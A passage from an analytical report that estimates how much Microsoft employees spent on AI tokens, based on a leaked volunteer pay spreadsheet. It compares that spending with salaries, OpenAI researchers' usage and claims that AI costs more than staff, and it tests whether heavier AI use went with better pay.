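where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, a measure of how widely the values spread. The entries of $16,000, $15,000 and $10,000 give an idea of σ if one treats them as the second, third and fourth highest of 350. Each of them then implies a value between 1.5 and 1.6. With a σ of 1.55, the mean comes to about $1,000, more than three times the median. Almost four in five contributors would have spent less than the mean, and the heaviest-spending tenth would account for about 60% of the total.

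The highest and lowest entries provide a check on the assumption. For 350 people and a σ of 1.55, the same curve gives an expected highest entry of about $27,000 and an expected lowest entry of about $3. The actual highest entry, which was not used to estimate σ, is $28,000, and Eastmoney puts the lowest amounts at a few dollars.

This agreement is closer than such a crude method would usually produce, so some of it is probably luck. The outlets report only the top entry in each of four divisions. If a second person in CoreAI entered $14,000, for instance, the published figures would not include it, and a few more entries like that would raise both σ and the mean. A range of $800 to $1,300 for the mean seems fair if the distribution is roughly lognormal.

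Individual totals can be much larger than any in the sheet. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a Fortune report that the heaviest user at Meta used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, worth more than $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. With the mostly cached mix of tokens assumed earlier, the total on Claude Opus 5 would be about $400,000, more than 14 times the $28,000 maximum among the 350 Microsoft volunteers. Some of Microsoft's other employees may well have spent more than $28,000.

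### How far 350 volunteers can represent Microsoft

Only 0.16% of Microsoft's staff filled in the AI column, as Eastmoney and TechRadar both stress. This small share is not the main weakness of the data, because the precision of a random sample depends on how many people are in it and hardly at all on the size of the company. If Microsoft had picked 350 employees at random and read their totals from its own records, the sample median would usually be within about a quarter of the true one, given the spread estimated above. A result of $300 would then suggest a true median between $245 and $370.

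The main weakness is that the 350 people chose to take part. They also all work in the United States, and nobody has published comparable figures for staff elsewhere, so it is unclear whether including those staff would raise or lower the median.

The number of contributors matters much more for individual divisions. No outlet has published the counts, but an even split would put 50 people in each of the seven. With 50 people, chance alone could move a median by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, so Cloud and AI's reported median of $325 could reflect a true median anywhere from $190 to $550. The medians reported for Security, Microsoft AI, Experiences and Devices, and Azure all fall within that range, so the order of these five divisions means little. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between CoreAI and Customer and Partner Solutions unless very few people from each took part.

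Self-selection could bias the figures in either direction. For example, the reported median would be too high if employees who run agents all day looked up their totals to see how they compare, while those who rarely use AI never opened the tracking tool.

The median may also be too low if heavy users or senior staff stayed away. Microsoft's management had begun to discourage tokenmaxxing in early August, so heavy users might have preferred not to write down a large number. HRKatha wrote that higher-paid or senior employees were less likely to contribute to an earlier edition of the sheet. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers one career stage above the middle had about 22% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those in the middle, while those in the two most junior stages had 13% to 14% lower odds. If senior engineers also spend more, their absence would lower the median, though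 probably not by much.

TNW warned that people with unusually good or bad outcomes have more reason to take part. That warning is mainly about pay. It would distort the AI column only if pay and AI use were linked, and Business Insider found no meaningful link between AI use and rewards among the contributors.

Even a moderate bias in who contributed would matter. If spending is spread as estimated above, and employees above the true median were twice as likely to contribute as those below it, a reported median of $300 would correspond to a true one of about $180. If they were half as likely, the true median would be about $490. Heavy users seem more likely to be overrepresented, because the sheet's anonymity removes most of their reason to hide their spending, while light users have little reason to look theirs up. The median for all of Microsoft's staff is therefore more likely to be below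 $300 than above it.

### Possible errors in the entries

TechRadar's suggestion that the $28,000 entry may be a mistake is reasonable, since several simple errors would produce it. An extra zero turns $2,800 into $28,000, and a missing decimal point turns $280.00 into 28000. Someone who entered the number of GitHub's one-cent credits instead of dollars would also record $280 of use as 28,000.

The case that the $28,000 entry is a mistake is still weak. One person could run enough agents to spend that much, and a top entry of about that size is consistent with the other large entries. But those entries could be wrong too, since the same slips could have produced a $16,000 or a $15,000. Only the person who typed the number, or someone with access to Microsoft's records, could confirm whether it is correct.

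A mistake in the top entry would affect the mean far more than the overall median. The mean would fall by $72 if the correct amount was $2,800, or by $79 if it was $280. In either case, CoreAI's $16,000 would become the highest entry in the sheet. The overall median would hardly change, because at most one person would move from the upper half to the lower. This is a good reason to rely on the median when some entries may be wrong.

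Ordinary entries could also contain smaller errors. Someone may have entered the total for a calendar month, which would be up to 11% too high for a 28-day window. People also looked up their totals on different days, so some windows may have ended before the August memo against tokenmaxxing and others after it.

Tokenmaxxing, the low-value or pointless prompting that Ynetnews describes, consumes real tokens, so an entry that includes it is still a correct record of AI spending. The entry would mislead only a reader who took it as a measure of work. It is unknown how much of the $300 median, or of the $28,000, came from such prompts.

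### Why $300 cannot be multiplied by the workforce

Multiplying $300 by 223,000 employees does not give a sound estimate of Microsoft's AI bill. The result would be about $67 million for 28 days, or $870 million for a year of 13 such periods.

Multiplying the median by the number of people underestimates total spending, even for the people in the spreadsheet. The median of $300 times 350 people gives $105,000. But their mean was at least $344, so they spent at least $120,300 in total, and the lognormal estimate would put the sum near $350,000. The total depends on the mean, and using the median instead leaves out most of what the heaviest users spend, which is much of the bill.

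Another error probably works in the opposite direction and makes the company-wide estimate too high. Employees in warehouses, legal departments or sales offices abroad may use very little AI, and the contributors likely include too few of them. Replacing the median with a mean of $1,000 would not fix the estimate, because the result of $223 million for 28 days, or $2.9 billion a year, would treat every employee as a typical volunteer. The two errors partly offset each other, but nobody outside Microsoft knows by how much. The price Microsoft actually pays for its tokens is also uncertain.

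### Comparison with Microsoft's own range for engineers

Microsoft's internal Copilot guide, revealed in 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*, puts AI spending for many engineers at hundreds to a few thousand dollars a month, according to TechRadar and ITPro.

The spreadsheet fits that range fairly well. Six of the seven division medians are between $241 and $975, and the seventh, $134 for Customer and Partner Solutions, is at the bottom of what "hundreds" could mean. If the lognormal estimate is about right, a little over half of the contributors entered amounts between $200 and $4,000. The difference between a month and 28 days is too small to matter here, since $300 for 28 days is about $326 for an average month.

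The entries of $10,000 and more are well outside the range but don't contradict it, because Microsoft described what many engineers spend, and the published maxima belong to four people out of 350. For the same reason, the guide can't be used to judge whether the $28,000 figure is genuine.

The two sources may also be less independent than they look. Employees copied their amounts from an internal tool, and Microsoft probably used the same records to write the guide. The agreement between the sources makes it unlikely that contributors invented their numbers or often mistyped them. But if Microsoft's system overpriced cached tokens or charged an agent's work to the wrong person, both the guide and the spreadsheet would contain the error.

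The guide also covers only engineers. It therefore supports the figures for CoreAI, where most contributors probably write code, better than those for a sales organisation. No comparable Microsoft statement about sales staff has come out, so the lowest median in the table is based only on what volunteers reported.

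## AI bills compared with salaries

The spreadsheet lists each contributor's AI spending beside their pay, but the outlets that reported on it published only medians and ranges. Readers of the coverage can therefore compare AI bills with salaries only in typical terms, not person by person.

### Pay in the 2026 spreadsheet

In the 2026 sheet, base pay ran from $111,000 to $134,000 at level 59 and from $239,100 to $280,000 at level 67, which Fortune (2022) describes as the last level before partner. People Matters, which gives these ranges, adds that people at level 67 reported bonuses of up to $110,000 and stock awards of up to $300,000. It also lists pay for six divisions:

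| Division | Base pay | Highest stock award |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and AI | $111,000–$450,000 | $1.4 million |
| Azure | $123,000–$252,000 | $294,000 |
| Experiences and Devices | $115,000–$253,100 | no figure |
| Microsoft AI | $134,000–$232,000 | $140,000 |
| Security | $122,000–$232,000 | no figure |
| Xbox | $134,000–$218,000 | no figure |

The coverage gives no pay ranges for CoreAI or for Customer and Partner Solutions, the divisions with the highest and lowest AI medians.

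TNW reports that cash bonuses across the sample ranged from $2,000 to $110,000, while People Matters mentions bonuses as high as $300,000. The $110,000 figure is the maximum at level 67, which TNW appears to have applied to everybody. The $300,000 figure is the maximum in Cloud and AI. Someone in that division reported a base salary of $450,000, far above the level 67 range, so the division very likely had contributors at partner level or higher, one of whom probably received the $300,000 bonus.

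The ranges also depend on who contributed. In Security, Microsoft AI and Xbox, the highest base salary is below the lowest at level 67, which suggests that nobody at that level in those divisions filled in the sheet. The table is therefore poor evidence that Security pays its senior staff less than Azure does.

Raises were small. According to TNW they ran from 0% to 3.5%, and People Matters puts those at level 67 between 0.5% and 1%.

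### A year of AI use against a year of pay

Salaries are yearly and the AI column covers 28 days, so multiplying the AI figures by 13 makes the two comparable. The overall median of $300 becomes $3,900 a year, and CoreAI's median of $975 becomes about $12,700.

| AI spend in 28 days | Per year | Share of $111,000 (lowest base, level 59) | Share of $280,000 (highest base, level 67) |
|---|---|---|---|
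| $300 (overall median) | $3,900 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| $975 (CoreAI median) | $12,675 | 11.4% | 4.5% |

The median contributor's AI use costs a small fraction of their pay. Among the divisions with published figures for both AI spending and salary, Security has the highest share. Its median of $526 comes to about $6,800 a year, which is 5.6% of the division's lowest base salary and 2.9% of its highest. In Azure and in Experiences and Devices, the shares are between 1.2% and 2.8%.

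AI spending looks larger next to raises than next to salaries. The largest raise in the sheet, 3.5%, would add $3,885 to a level 59 salary of $111,000, almost exactly the yearly median for AI spending. A level 67 employee on $280,000 got a 1% raise of $2,800, less than that median. A raise recurs every year and later raises build on it, so it costs the company more in the long run than one year of AI use at the same price. Still, an employee who got no raise could reasonably notice that the company spent several thousand dollars on AI tokens for their job.

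The highest entry, $28,000, is an unreliable basis for a yearly estimate because the coverage singled it out as the largest of 350. The top spender in one period will usually rank lower in the next, since part of the reason for the high spending was probably temporary. The person may have used agents to move a large body of code to a new system, or left one running by accident. At $28,000 in each of thirteen windows, the year would come to $364,000, which is more than any base salary at level 67 and 81% of the $450,000 in Cloud and AI. If the other twelve windows cost $1,000 each, the year would come to $40,000, or 14% of a $280,000 salary. The person could also keep spending this much, or spend more as agents take on longer jobs, but a single window is no evidence of that.

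In a caption, Landymore calls the $28,000 "probably more than their salary". This is right for base pay over the same 28 days, because anyone with a base salary below $364,000 earns less than $28,000 in that time. The remark would mislead a reader who takes "salary" to mean yearly pay, since $28,000 is a quarter of the lowest base salary in the sheet.

The yearly median of $3,900 is the typical yearly cost only if each person spends roughly the same amount in every window. If what people spent in each window were instead drawn at random from the lognormal distribution estimated earlier, almost everyone would have an expensive window or two in a year, and the median yearly total would be around $10,000. That is 9% of a $111,000 salary and 3.6% of a $280,000 salary. The typical yearly cost is probably somewhere between $3,900 and $10,000, because people keep their jobs and habits from month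 to month but their projects change.

### Bonus, stock and benefits

AI spending is a smaller share of an employee's total cost than of base salary, and the difference is largest for senior staff. Someone at level 67 who received the highest base salary, bonus and stock award reported at that level would earn $690,000. The median yearly AI spending is 0.6% of that total, compared with 1.4% of base salary, and the CoreAI median is 1.8%, compared with 4.5%. The three maximums may come from different people, so $690,000 is an upper limit for the contributors at that level.

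Stock and bonuses make less difference at lower levels. Neowin's *Microsoft employees leak details about their salaries* gives figures from the 2025 sheet for software engineers at level 61: base pay of $128,000 to $170,000, bonuses of $11,300 to $27,000 and stock awards of $10,800 to $36,000. The lowest amounts add up to about $150,000, so median AI spending is 2.6% of total pay, compared with 3.0% of base pay. With the highest amounts, it is 1.7% of total pay, compared with 2.3% of base pay.

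Employees usually receive the shares in a stock award in instalments over several years, so counting a whole award as one year's pay overstates a recent joiner's income. It is about right for someone who has received similar awards for years, because they receive instalments from several awards at once.

The spreadsheet also leaves out what Microsoft pays for health insurance, retirement contributions and payroll taxes. If these added a quarter to a $200,000 salary, median AI spending would drop from just under 2% of base pay to 1.6% of the total. The share would probably be lower still if it were calculated from Microsoft's own cost for tokens instead of list prices.

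### How much time the AI has to save

A yearly percentage does not tell a manager whether the money was well spent. One simple test is to ask how many hours of an employee's time cost as much as the AI did:

Break-even hours = AI spend ÷ (yearly salary ÷ 2,080)

A year of 52 forty-hour weeks has 2,080 working hours. A salary of $200,000 is a reasonable example for an engineer because it is close to the 2025 average for software engineers in Cloud + AI. HRKatha reports slightly lower averages for Security ($189,285) and Commerce + Ecosystems ($191,597). At $200,000, an hour costs about $96, so $300 of AI use equals 3.1 hours of salary. A 28-day window has 20 eight-hour working days, so the AI has to save about nine minutes per working day to cover its cost.

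| AI spend in 28 days | Hours at $111,000 | Hours at $200,000 | Hours at $280,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| $975 | 18.3 | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| $28,000 | 525 | 291 | 208 |

With bonus, stock and benefits, an engineer with a $200,000 salary might cost the company $300,000 a year. The break-even time would then be about two hours for a $300 AI bill and just under seven hours for the CoreAI median.

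The last row exceeds 160 hours at every salary shown. An employee who uses $28,000 of AI in a window does not have enough working hours to justify it by saving time on their own job. To justify the spending, the agents would have to do work that otherwise required other people, about 1.8 full-time colleagues at $200,000 each, or produce something worth more than the salaries it would have taken to make it.

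Saving three hours out of 160 is a low bar, but the calculation leaves out much of what determines whether anyone meets it, including the time spent instructing the agent and checking its output. If an agent writes code that would have taken an engineer four hours, but the engineer spends an hour explaining the job and two hours reading and correcting the result, the saving is only one hour. A failed attempt saves no time but still uses tokens and the engineer's attention.

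OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 6 September on the company's own researchers, says that over the preceding six months, more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. OpenAI does not state how long the interventions took, which matters because a one-line correction would hardly affect the break-even point, while an afternoon of debugging would wipe out most of the gain.

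Quality can matter more than time. If an engineer accepts code with a hidden fault, a colleague may spend days finding it months later, and nobody will count those days as part of the AI's cost. An agent can also save time that nobody credits to it, by writing tests that the engineer would have skipped.

The value of the hours saved also depends on how workers use them. TNW cites its earlier reporting that workers mostly waste the time AI saves them. If an engineer finishes three hours early and does nothing useful with that time, Microsoft has paid both the salary and the AI bill and gained nothing.

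An average can also hide waste. If the first $100 of tokens saves an engineer five hours and the next $200 saves nothing, the full $300 still passes the test, even though two thirds of it was wasted. A manager deciding whether to cut a budget needs to know how much time the last dollars saved. The spreadsheet has no column for time saved, so it cannot show how many contributors got more from their AI use than it cost.

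### The claim that AI costs more than employees

A much stronger claim about AI costs was circulating three months before the spreadsheet leaked. The headline of *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, a Fortune article of 22 May (Angelo, 2026), included the words "Using the tech is more expensive than paying human employees". Fortune (2026) had already written on 28 April that AI was costing technology companies more than their employees did.

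Most of Angelo's evidence does not compare AI spending with salaries. Microsoft cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, which suggests that they cost more than it wanted to spend, though it also had its own product, Copilot CLI, to promote. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, which mostly shows that the budget was too small for the demand. Without knowing the size of that budget, a reader cannot tell how the spending compared with engineers' salaries. Uber later introduced a monthly cap of $1,500 per employee, which would come to $18,000 a year, or 9% of a $200,000 salary.

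The article also relies on forecasts from Gartner, a research firm, which expects that running a very large language model will cost AI companies nearly 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, but that their customers' bills will rise anyway. The forecasts do not include a comparison with payroll.

The only direct comparison comes from Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, who told the news site Axios that for his team the cost of computing was "far beyond the costs of the employees". IBTimes UK's *'Cost Of Compute Far Beyond Employees'* dates the reported remark to 26 April. A team like that develops AI models, and training and testing them takes many expensive chips, whether or not the team's members use chatbots. As the outlets quote him, Catanzaro did not separate this cost from the cost of AI that his staff use as a tool. His remark is quite believable as a description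 of a deep-learning group at a company that makes AI chips, but it is weak evidence about an accountant, or even an ordinary software engineer.

Coverage of the remark often adds an academic finding. Shibu (2026), in *Nvidia VP Says AI Costs ‘Far’ More Than Human Employees*, says a 2024 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that automation makes economic sense in about 23% of jobs and that people are cheaper in the other 77%. The study was about computer vision, the automatic analysis of images, and its 23% referred to wages for tasks of that kind, so it has little bearing on what coding agents cost in 2026.

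The study and Catanzaro's remark also make different comparisons, and the slogan that AI "costs more than employees" doesn't distinguish between them. Catanzaro compared a team's computing bill with its pay, while the MIT researchers asked whether a machine could do a particular task more cheaply than a person. Over 28 days, an engineer on $200,000 a year with a $300 AI bill costs Microsoft about fifty times as much as the AI. Yet if the AI saved that engineer only one hour, the work would have been cheaper without it. Agent use costing $28,000 over the same period could exceed an engineer's pay and still save money if Microsoft would otherwise have needed three more engineers, whose base salaries would come to about $46,000.

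The spreadsheet is mainly relevant to the claim that AI bills exceed pay, which its top entries support for a handful of people. The $28,000 entry is more than 28 days of base pay on any salary below $364,000. The threshold is $208,000 for CoreAI's highest entry of $16,000, $195,000 for the $15,000 in Cloud and AI, and $130,000 for the $10,000 in Security. No outlet gives these four people's salaries. The person in Security probably earned more in 28 days than the AI cost, because $130,000 is near the bottom of that division's range.

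Under the lognormal estimate, about two of the 350 contributors would have spent more on AI in a window than an employee paid $200,000 a year earns in the same period. If everyone earned only $111,000, about five would have. So the claim may hold for roughly one contributor in a hundred, and only when a single window's spending is compared with base pay.

The median is far too low to support the claim, but a company pays the total bill, so the mean is the better test. If every person in the upper half had entered $28,000 and everyone else $300, the mean would still be only $14,150, or about $184,000 a year. Even in that unrealistic case, AI would cost only about as much as an engineer's average base salary, before any bonus or stock. With the more realistic mean of $800 to $1,300 estimated earlier, AI would cost between $10,400 and $16,900 a year per contributor, or about 5% to 8% of a $200,000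 salary. Volunteers are not a random sample of Microsoft, but self-selection would have to be extraordinarily strong to hide AI costs that exceeded staff costs.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

The claim looks much stronger at OpenAI, at least at list prices. OpenAI's September report valued its median researcher's use of coding agents at more than $600 a day in mid-August. A second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, valued the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Tunguz, a venture capitalist who writes about OpenAI's data, gives a lower figure of $14 a day for late March.

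These amounts differ so much because use grew quickly between the dates. Emberson measured the growth rate for the research group Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. An increase from $14 to $600 in about 140 days is a doubling roughly every 26 days. The increase from $600 to $2,400 between mid-August and mid-October is two more doublings in two months. OpenAI valued the tokens at its public prices in both reports, so a switch from internal cost to list price cannot explain the increase. A move to more expensive models might explain part of it.

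| Period | OpenAI's median per day | Over 20 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Late March 2026 | $14 | $280 |
| Mid-August 2026 | over $600 | over $12,000 |
| October 2026 | $2,400 | $48,000 |

The August row covers the same month as the Microsoft spreadsheet. OpenAI's median researcher was then using about 40 times as much AI as the median Microsoft contributor and 12 times as much as the median contributor in CoreAI. The Microsoft contributors were using roughly as much in August as OpenAI's researchers had in late March.

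The figure of more than $7,000 a day mentioned earlier was OpenAI's 90th percentile in mid-August, so about a tenth of its researchers used at least that much. By the time of the November report, the heaviest users had reached up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. At that rate, one of them could match the Microsoft employee's 28-day total in less than two days.

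Over 260 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $624,000 a year. That is well above the highest base salary in the Microsoft sheet and close to the $690,000 that a level 67 employee would get with the top salary, bonus and stock award. Such projections depend on how many days are counted. Tunguz counts all 365 and gets $2.5 million a year for the 90th percentile, while 260 working days would give $1.8 million. With use doubling every month, neither number is a sound forecast of what anyone will spend in a year.

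OpenAI may well spend less on a researcher's tokens than on the researcher's pay, because it does not pay list price for its own models. It also sells tokens, so it has an interest in presenting heavy use as normal. The company counts any member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The median for those who do research themselves could be higher or lower.

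The Rundown AI reports that in October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their average daily peak. Altogether, the agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, compared with 3.1 per human workday in mid-August. Running time measures activity, and some of it produced little of value. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers complained of "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

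OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the most advanced agents. The median answer was 40%, which would leave six people in a team of ten working with agents. At October's rate, those six would use about $940,000 of tokens in three months. At list prices, the exchange would therefore save money only if each of the four departing colleagues cost more than about $234,000 for the quarter, or $936,000 a year. The answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of value, because the question was hypothetical and the respondents were not paying for the tokens.

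### Other companies and forecasts

Few companies have published AI spending per person. Microsoft's internal guide gives no exact upper figure for engineers' AI spending. Assuming a maximum of $3,000 a month, the yearly cost would be $36,000 per engineer, or 18% of a $200,000 salary.

Meta's token use provides a rough check on the mean of $1,000 estimated for the Microsoft contributors. According to Fortune's April article, 10% of Meta's workforce is about 8,000 people, which implies about 80,000 employees. They used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 750 million each. With the mostly cached mix assumed earlier and Claude Opus prices, that is about $1,090 per person in 30 days, close to the Microsoft estimate. The widely quoted total of $900 million assumes $15 per million tokens, which would be $11,250 per person in 30 days, or $137,000 a year. The estimate based on mostly cached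 tokens seems more realistic for a company whose staff rely on agents.

Falling prices make today's ratio a poor guide to later years. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compiled current and past prices for running AI benchmarks and found that the price of a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of five to ten per year. If Microsoft's engineers kept doing the same work with AI, the yearly median of $3,900 could fall to between $390 and $780 within a year. But Gundlach and colleagues note that much recent progress has depended on more expensive models, and employees with access to a better model tend to use it.

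ITPro reports that an index of token prices fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September. Even so, the dollar value of the median OpenAI researcher's usage was about four times as high in October as in August.

ITPro also cites a Gartner projection that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. The median Microsoft contributor's AI spending would have to grow about 51-fold to reach $200,000 a year by the end of 2028, doubling roughly every five months. Spending at the estimated mean of $1,000 per window would have to double about every seven months. Use at OpenAI has grown much faster, but its researchers get their tokens from their own employer. A company that buys tokens from a supplier has more reason to stop the growth long before the bill matches a salary.

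## Whether heavier AI use went with better pay

Business Insider also compared the AI column with the pay columns and found no meaningful link between contributors' AI use and their bonus rating, merit raise (the yearly increase in base pay) or chance of promotion, according to TNW and Eastmoney. TNW concludes that Microsoft pays more for working on AI but not for using it heavily.

That conclusion goes further than the data support. A few hundred volunteers are enough to reveal a strong link but not a weak one, and the AI column covers a period after the year that the rewards were for. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that heavy users, as a group, got much better bonuses or raises that summer.

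### What Business Insider compared

Neither outlet reports a correlation coefficient, the usual measure of such a link. It runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two quantities don't rise or fall together. The outlets also don't give the number of people compared, which may be below 350 if some contributors left their raise or rating blank. "Meaningful" could refer to a statistical test or to a reporter's judgement of a chart.

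The result could depend on whether Business Insider used the raw dollar amounts, because an ordinary correlation gives more weight to people far from the mean. If the mean is about $1,000, as estimated earlier, the $28,000 entry is $27,000 above it, while the median is only $700 below. The top spender's raise would then count almost 39 times as much as the median contributor's, so one poor raise could hide a pattern among everyone else. Using each contributor's rank by AI spending instead of the dollar amount would avoid this.

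The list of outcomes leaves out stock, which varies far more than raises do. A manager might well use stock to reward an engineer's work with AI. Business Insider may have checked it too, because Eastmoney says AI use had no clear link with "rewards" in general before naming the three outcomes.

### How Microsoft decides rewards

Microsoft's managers assess each employee's "impact" over the financial year and set rewards based on it. In 2023 they chose among four categories, including "Successful Impact", and employees did not see which one their manager chose, according to HRKatha's *Microsoft introduces secret performance-rating system for managers* (2023).

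By 2025 the outcomes ran from 0 to 200 and determined bonuses and stock. TechSpot puts the average at 100 and describes people between 60 and 80 as lower performers. Windows Central's *Improve or leave* (2025) reprints an email in which Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, promised to show managers the "payout percentages" for the outcomes. If these are percentages of a target bonus, an engineer with a $30,000 target would get $18,000 at 60 and $42,000 at 140. Employees with an outcome of 0 or 60 also could not move to another team.

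Microsoft changed the system again in 2026, adopting five rating levels and putting more emphasis on distinguishing between employees, according to Chowdhury (2026), *‘Retired’: Microsoft phases out Perspectives peer feedback tool*. HRD's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce* reports that managers also no longer had to tie stock grants directly to cash bonuses.

These changes probably applied to the rewards announced in August 2026. If so, larger differences between employees would make a link with AI use easier to detect, but a bonus rating would be a poorer guide to someone's total rewards because stock was decided separately. Chowdhury adds that Microsoft told managers to reduce the number of people in senior engineering positions, which probably left fewer promotions available, regardless of AI use.

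A manager may also think highly of an engineer but give an ordinary bonus because the budget is tight. According to Royle, Kathleen Hogan, then Microsoft's chief people officer, wrote in 2023 that "fewer employees will be able to receive exceptional rewards" and that more would have to be in the middle of the range.

### The AI column covers the wrong period

The rewards announced in August 2026 were for work done between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026. The AI column covers the latest 28 days, so a total looked up after 27 July includes no spending from that year. Since Microsoft typically tells employees their rewards in August, nearly every pair of figures in the sheet probably combines pay for one financial year with AI use from the next.

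Managers made their decisions before the announcement. Royle reports that the 2023 yearly cycle began with performance reviews in April. On a similar schedule in 2026, managers would have formed much of their opinion before GitHub started billing by the token in June. AI use in August could not have influenced those decisions, so it can only be a stand-in for the same person's AI use during the previous year.

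How good a stand-in it is depends on how stable people's habits are. Microsoft cancelled most of its Claude Code licences and introduced budget targets during 2026, so some heavy users from the winter may have been light users by August, and the reverse. If this reshuffling had nothing to do with rewards, then

correlation in the sheet = correlation with the year's use × correlation between August's use and the year's use

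Suppose AI use over the full year had a correlation of 0.30 with bonus ratings, and August's use had a correlation of 0.5 with the year's. In the sheet, August's use would then have a correlation of only 0.15 with bonus ratings, so a moderate link would look weak even without the effects of chance.

The timing also means that pay decisions could have affected AI use. An employee who learned in early August that there would be no raise might stop experimenting with agents, or might use them more in the hope of a better result next year. Either response would change the August figures even if AI use had no effect on pay.

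### How weak a link could go unnoticed

Even with the right period, a test can miss a weak correlation by chance. The table shows how likely a standard test with a 5% risk of a false alarm is to detect a true correlation of a given size in a random sample. The last column uses a sample of 50 people, the number in each division if the 350 were split evenly among the seven divisions.

| True correlation | Share of variation explained | Detected with 350 people | Detected with 50 people |
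|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 15% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 46% | 11% |
| 0.15 | 2.25% | 80% | 18% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 97% | 28% |
| 0.30 | 9% | over 99% | 56% |

With 350 people, a test would detect a correlation of 0.15 four times in five but would miss one of 0.10 more than half the time. In a single division of 50, the correlation would have to be about 0.39 for the test to detect it four times in five.

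A correlation of 0.15 explains little of the variation in pay, but the difference could still matter to employees. Suppose bonuses at one level have a standard deviation of $10,000. With the spread of AI spending estimated earlier, this correlation would mean that people who used $1,400 of AI in a window got bonuses averaging $1,500 more than those of people who used $300. Business Insider could have missed such a difference, especially if August's use didn't reflect the year's well.

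Without the correlation coefficient, "no meaningful link" could describe more than one result. A correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.10, which would exclude all but a very weak link between the two columns. But Business Insider could also have found a correlation of 0.08 and judged it too small to matter, and that interval would run from −0.03 to 0.18.

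Promotions are harder to test because most people don't get one in a given year. If, for illustration, 15% of the contributors were promoted, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the promotion rate was about 21% in the heavier-using half and 10% in the lighter half. Heavy users could therefore have been 50% more likely to be promoted, and the test might easily miss it.

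These calculations assume a random sample, and self-selection adds an error that they leave out.

### How divisions and levels can mislead

Differences between divisions can hide a link between AI spending and raises that exists within each division, or make one appear when neither division has it. This invented example shows both cases for six people in two divisions. Each person's AI spending stays the same from one case to the other, and only the raises change.

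| Division | AI spend in 28 days | Raise, case A | Raise, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $50 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Sales | $200 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Sales | $350 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Engineering | $450 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Engineering | $600 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Engineering | $750 | 2.0% | 2.5% |

In case A, each additional $150 of AI use goes with a raise half a point higher in both divisions. But raises are lower in engineering than in sales, and the correlation across all six people is exactly zero. An analyst who ignored the divisions would miss the perfect correlation within each one.

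In case B, AI use and raises have no correlation within either division. Engineering staff use more AI and also get higher raises, perhaps because competitors are trying to hire them, so the correlation across all six people is 0.77. The analyst would now report a strong link, even though heavier users don't get higher raises than their colleagues in either division.

A correlation between AI use and all the stock Microsoft employees hold could reflect what they work on rather than how much AI they use. TNW reports that engineers working on generative AI get larger initial stock grants than colleagues at the same level elsewhere, and more frequent grants outside the yearly review. These engineers probably also use more AI than most.

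Seniority could produce a version of case A. According to People Matters, raises at level 67 were no higher than 1%, well below the sheet's maximum. Senior people may also use more AI. Gergely found distinguished engineers among the top five users on Microsoft's internal ranking and vice-presidents among the top 20, though many of them write little code. If AI use also rises with seniority at lower levels, heavy users would tend to have small percentage raises because they are senior, and this could cancel out a real advantage for heavy users within each level.

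A fairer test would compare people in the same division and at the same level. Seven divisions and the nine levels from 59 to 67 make 63 groups, with an average of fewer than six contributors each, so an analyst could learn little from any single group. A regression, which statistically combines the comparisons within groups, could still estimate the average link between AI spending and pay using nearly all of the 350 entries. Neither TNW nor Eastmoney mentions such an adjustment.

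### What Microsoft told managers about AI use

In June 2025 Julia Liuson, a division president in charge of Microsoft's developer tools, told managers to take AI use into account when they assessed staff. According to HR Grapevine (2025), she wrote that using AI was "no longer optional" and should be part of managers' "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact". The company was reportedly considering a formal measure of AI use for the next financial year, which the August 2026 rewards covered.

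A Microsoft spokesperson gave a different impression in UC Today's *Microsoft Reportedly Moves to Link Employee Reviews With AI Usage*, saying that the company was encouraging AI adoption but that "there is no formal review of an employee's AI usage". Both statements can be true, because a manager can form a general view of whether someone works well with AI without using a score or a minimum number of tokens.

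Liuson's instruction covered only part of the company. If managers followed it closely, its effect on pay should be clearest among people who build developer tools. Some of them work in CoreAI, the division with the highest median AI spending in the sheet. But an analysis of all 350 contributors would dilute a link found in only one division, and a separate analysis of CoreAI would probably include too few people to detect it.

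By August 2026 Microsoft had shifted its emphasis to results. Jay Parikh, who runs CoreAI, wrote in a memo to staff that "we are optimizing for more impact per token", according to TechRadar. By that standard, an engineer who does the same work with fewer tokens is doing better. Microsoft's Copilot guidelines also set no target for individual spending. The memo came too late to affect that year's rewards, though some managers may already have thought the same way.

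Engineers may still have believed that managers looked at their token counts. One Microsoft engineer told Gergely that they used tokens needlessly because they didn't want to be seen using too few, which suggests they were more worried about falling below a minimum than hopeful of a bonus. If managers do mark down people who hardly use AI but give no credit for use beyond a modest level, a correlation across all contributors could easily miss the penalty. The penalty would be especially hard to detect if people who barely use AI tended to leave the column blank, because the comparison would then exclude them.

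### Why heavy users might not earn more

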